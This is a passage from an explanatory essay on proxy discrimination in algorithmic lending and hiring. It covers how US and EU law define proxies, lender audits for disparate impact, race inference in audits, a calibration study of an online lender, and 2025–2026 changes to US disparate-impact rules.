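US constitutional law uses a third definition of discrimination, based on intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, rather than despite that effect.

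The table applies the three definitions to Hellman's two examples and to education in Adult.

| Definition of a proxy | Support group, for genetic risk | Zip code, for race | Education in Adult, for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts only through the protected attribute | Yes | No | No, since it also predicts income within each race |
| Past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Probably not | Yes | Arguably, because of segregated schooling |
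| Someone chose it to select by the attribute | No | No | No |

Hellman thinks that people use the word in all three ways, but that the useful question is when the law should treat a feature as if it were the protected attribute. The answer depends partly on what discrimination is. If it requires a person to take race as a reason for acting, machine learning will almost never involve proxies, because an algorithm has no reasons. If it is enough that race caused the treatment, many more features could count as proxies. Hellman prefers the causal view, but adds that a feature should count only if using it can demean people as using race can.

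The US Justice Department has applied the intentional definition to policies meant to help minorities. Hellman reports that a memorandum of July 29, 2025 from Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria violate federal law if someone designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. Its examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting. Under this reading, a model that learned to reward education would be lawful, but a university might break the law if it favoured applicants whose parents had no degree in order to admit more Black students. Hellman notes that scholars still dispute whether such an intention is enough to make a neutral policy unconstitutional.

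### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination in the EU

EU law treats a small class of proxies more strictly. Direct discrimination there doesn't require intent, and a decision-maker generally can't justify it, even by showing that the attribute improves predictions. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, although sex helps predict claims.

Weerts and colleagues argue that a model can discriminate directly without receiving the protected attribute. To do so, it must use a feature that has an "inextricable link" to the attribute and significantly influences someone's worse result. These conditions correspond to proxy capacity and proxy use, but capacity here requires much more than a correlation.

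The courts have never set out a precise test. The Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex. In a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. This was direct sex discrimination because men aged 60 to 64 had to pay and women of the same age did not. British judges require everyone disadvantaged by a rule to belong to the protected group. The Court of Justice has been more flexible, finding that a workplace ban on large religious or political signs could discriminate directly by religion, although some people wear such signs for political reasons.

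Weerts and colleagues infer from these cases that the link between a proxy and a protected attribute has to be deterministic. Courts often ask whether the rule would have applied to a person "but for" their protected attribute. In Adult, the relationship feature almost certainly meets this test as a proxy for sex, because "husband" and "wife" are defined by sex and a husband would be in another category if he were a woman. A claimant would still have to show that the model used the feature to their disadvantage, for example by changing "wife" to "husband" and checking whether the score rose.

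Native country would probably fail as a proxy for race. Even Laos, which perfectly predicts race in Adult, has too few records to prove much. It also isn't clear that people's native country would have been different but for their race. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that country of birth alone can't establish a person's ethnic origin, which would probably exclude even Haiti and Jamaica, despite their strong link to race in Adult. Using native country could still be indirect discrimination, which an organisation can defend with a proportionate reason.

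The European test and Prince and Schwarcz's definition can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Being a husband predicts a high income even among men, so the relationship attribute isn't a proxy for sex under their definition, though it probably is under EU law.

### Using race only for audits and training

Kamiran and Calders wanted developers to use protected attributes while building a model but not when applying it. This can reveal and reduce a gap between groups without giving two otherwise identical applicants different answers. Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues describe follow only part of this approach, using race to audit models and sometimes to choose between finished ones, but rarely to train them.

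A lender usually rates each model by how directly it affects customers, then tests the riskiest ones for disparate impact. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. For the made-up classifier in the first section, the ratio would be 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5. Other lenders compare predicted default rates with each group's past defaults and see little legal risk if the model doesn't widen the difference between groups.

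If a test shows a problem, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most do this by dropping one feature at a time and retraining. A few build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Several participants thought that dropping single features was useless for complex models, which fits the finding that other columns can replace a deleted one.

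The search often fails because lenders won't accept any loss of performance. One regulator had seen several companies that allowed none. At some firms, modellers rejected alternatives over tiny differences in AUC, although the same firms let models deteriorate by several percent before retraining them. Executives make the final decision and can overrule the fair-lending team.

Many lenders also keep information on race from the people who build their models, for fear of disparate treatment. Some don't show them the audit results, so an engineer may learn that a model failed but not why. One institution limits how many times modellers can run an automatic bias estimator, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information.

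Critics argue that choosing a model for its racial results is itself a decision based on race. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against a New Jersey rule on disparate impact, saying the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

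The usual reply is that the chosen model still applies the same rule to everyone. Black and colleagues think that lenders exaggerate the legal risk of newer correction methods, and some lenders' lawyers already let them use race data to compare finished models. The same-rule argument is more convincing when several models perform equally well, since the lender has to choose one of them anyway. It is weaker for a model trained to achieve parity, because Lipton and his co-authors showed that such a model may favour features common in one group.

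European privacy law is a further obstacle because racial or ethnic origin, unlike sex, belongs to the special categories of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring. Article 10(5) lets providers of these systems process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The exception doesn't authorise using race as an input to decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

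### Audits that have to infer race

US lenders generally may not ask borrowers about race outside mortgage lending, so they estimate it for audits. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines surnames with addresses. Many participants told Black and colleagues that it spread after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a paper on how to use it. Lenders have some options to collect race from borrowers, but having an accepted way to estimate it gives them a reason not to.

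Guessing workers' race can distort an audit, as the invented town shows. Suppose an auditor knows only where each worker lives. In the South 160 of the 320 workers are Black, and in the North 40 of the 680 are. The true gap in high-income rates is 16 points. If the auditor counts everyone in the South as Black and everyone in the North as White, the rates are 24.0% and 31.1%, so the gap seems to be only 7.1 points. It seems smaller because each guessed group includes both Black and White workers.

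Weighting each worker by the probability of being Black or White doesn't solve the problem. The estimated gap is then 4.2 points, which equals the true gap multiplied by R², the share of the variation in race explained by address.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose instead that 20% of workers in the South and 35% in the North have high incomes, whatever their race. The true racial gap is 9 points, because a larger share of Black workers than white workers live in the South. Counting everyone in the South as Black gives 15 points, while weighting by probability gives the correct 9. To choose the right method, an auditor needs to know how income depends on race and address, which is hard to find out without data on workers' actual race.

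### Using race in predictions

The last position allows a model to use each applicant's race, but its supporters want this for different reasons. Lipton and his co-authors prefer separate cutoffs for each group as an open way to equalise selection rates. Others want to include race as an ordinary feature so that scores are calibrated within each group. These two uses can have opposite effects on the same people.

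The best evidence on calibration comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a large US online lending platform that approves and prices loans automatically, without using race or gender. The audit used records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including repayments and all the features in the platform's risk model. It inferred race from names and addresses, and gender from first names.

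The researchers compared the lender's profits across groups, using a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn similar returns. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much for their level of risk. The researchers measured profit by the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, equal the amount lent.

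Comparing default rates would have been misleading. A lender might correctly approve everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Accurate prices would compensate for this difference.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men had therefore received favourable terms relative to their risk.

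Coots and colleagues tested other explanations for the low returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. The lender aims for lower returns on safer loans, but these borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the lender's targets for them were among the highest. The researchers also tested whether these borrowers were better at rejecting bad offers. They used 125,345 loan applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, and the differences in returns remained.

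They then looked for errors in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a race- and gender-blind model on the same features. It was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It was well calibrated for men, but slightly overestimated the risk for women. The platform's own model appears to have made the same errors, because among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

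A second model, which also received the estimates of race and gender, was calibrated for every group. The table shows how using it would have changed the lender's decisions.

| Borrowers | Return on loans | Race- and gender-blind estimate of risk | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | About right | +1 point | Almost none |
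| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Almost none |

Keeping race and gender would have removed a disadvantage for women and an advantage for Black borrowers. Adding race to the model in the invented town also lowers Black workers' average score. Whether keeping race in a model helps Black applicants therefore depends on which way the race-blind model errs. In the town, separate cutoffs chosen for parity would instead select more Black workers.

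Most borrowers do better with a lower interest rate, so many Black borrowers who repaid benefited. But the lower return doesn't mean that every Black borrower gained. Some people whom the more accurate model would have rejected probably defaulted, which can damage a credit record for years.

The audit covers one lender and can't detect every kind of discrimination. For example, a lender could reject minority applicants at random and still earn equal returns on the loans it made. Inferring race may also have made the differences look smaller than they were. The second model received probabilities based partly on addresses, so some of its improvement might come from information about neighbourhoods. The direction of the error is plausible, though, because other researchers have found that ordinary credit scores also underestimate Black borrowers' risk.

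A Black applicant could reasonably object to the second model. It might charge them more than a white applicant with identical finances because other Black borrowers had defaulted, and the 1974 law was meant to stop that kind of decision. Defenders can reply that every risk model judges people by how similar people have behaved, and that leaving out gender made some reliable women pay more because of men's defaults. Coots and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two ideas of fairness, one that decisions should ignore race and gender, and the other that people with similar risk should get similar prices. They give the second model's figures only as an illustration, because using it would be illegal.

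The lender would gain little overall accuracy from using race and gender. The AUC was 0.667 with them and 0.665 without them, a difference within the margin of error. Removing race from Adult also barely changed accuracy. The case for using race therefore depends on how errors differ between groups.

Collecting race for this purpose would also create a practical problem, because many applicants would skip the question or give a different answer if "Black" raised their interest rate. Coots and colleagues suggest looking for new features that explain the remaining difference in risk, such as whether someone has family who could help in a crisis. But nobody knows which features would be enough, and questions about family support might be as intrusive as a question about race.

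### US disparate-impact rules in late 2026

The US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and guidance. The main change for lending came on April 22, 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the official page on the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, says a new rule removed the "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the test had been in the regulation since 1977.

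The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. These programmes had been a narrow legal way to use race to help borrowers.

The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. The CFPB expected the rule to lower lenders' compliance costs but had no data to estimate the savings. It accepted that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

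According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws on housing and age discrimination, but the CFPB argues that the Act has no comparable language about effects. Black and colleagues respond that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, and that a regulator's rule doesn't settle what the Act means.

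On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community lenders and developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

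Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the rule to have its largest effects in credit cards, car finance and unsecured personal loans, the type of loan that Coots and colleagues audited. State laws also remain in force. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and employment, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

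Employment law differs because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An agency can't repeal that provision, but it can stop enforcing it or interpret it narrowly. On June 9, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on law, concluded that the provision is unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies it. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race.

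The opinion would presume that hiring tests are job-related and allow liability only when a connection to the job is implausible. Former leaders of the agencies involved say this contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They also criticise its reliance on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case about the New Haven firefighters' exams.

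The EEOC also plans to withdraw the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, which tell employers how to show that a test with unequal results is related to the job. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. The withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the same guidelines.

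These changes could affect lenders' audits even if courts later reject the CFPB's reading of the law. Participants told Black and colleagues that they tested their models mainly because regulators regularly examined them, and worried much less about private lawsuits. One lender's lawyer said that without the legal risk, the company wouldn't review its models for discrimination at all.
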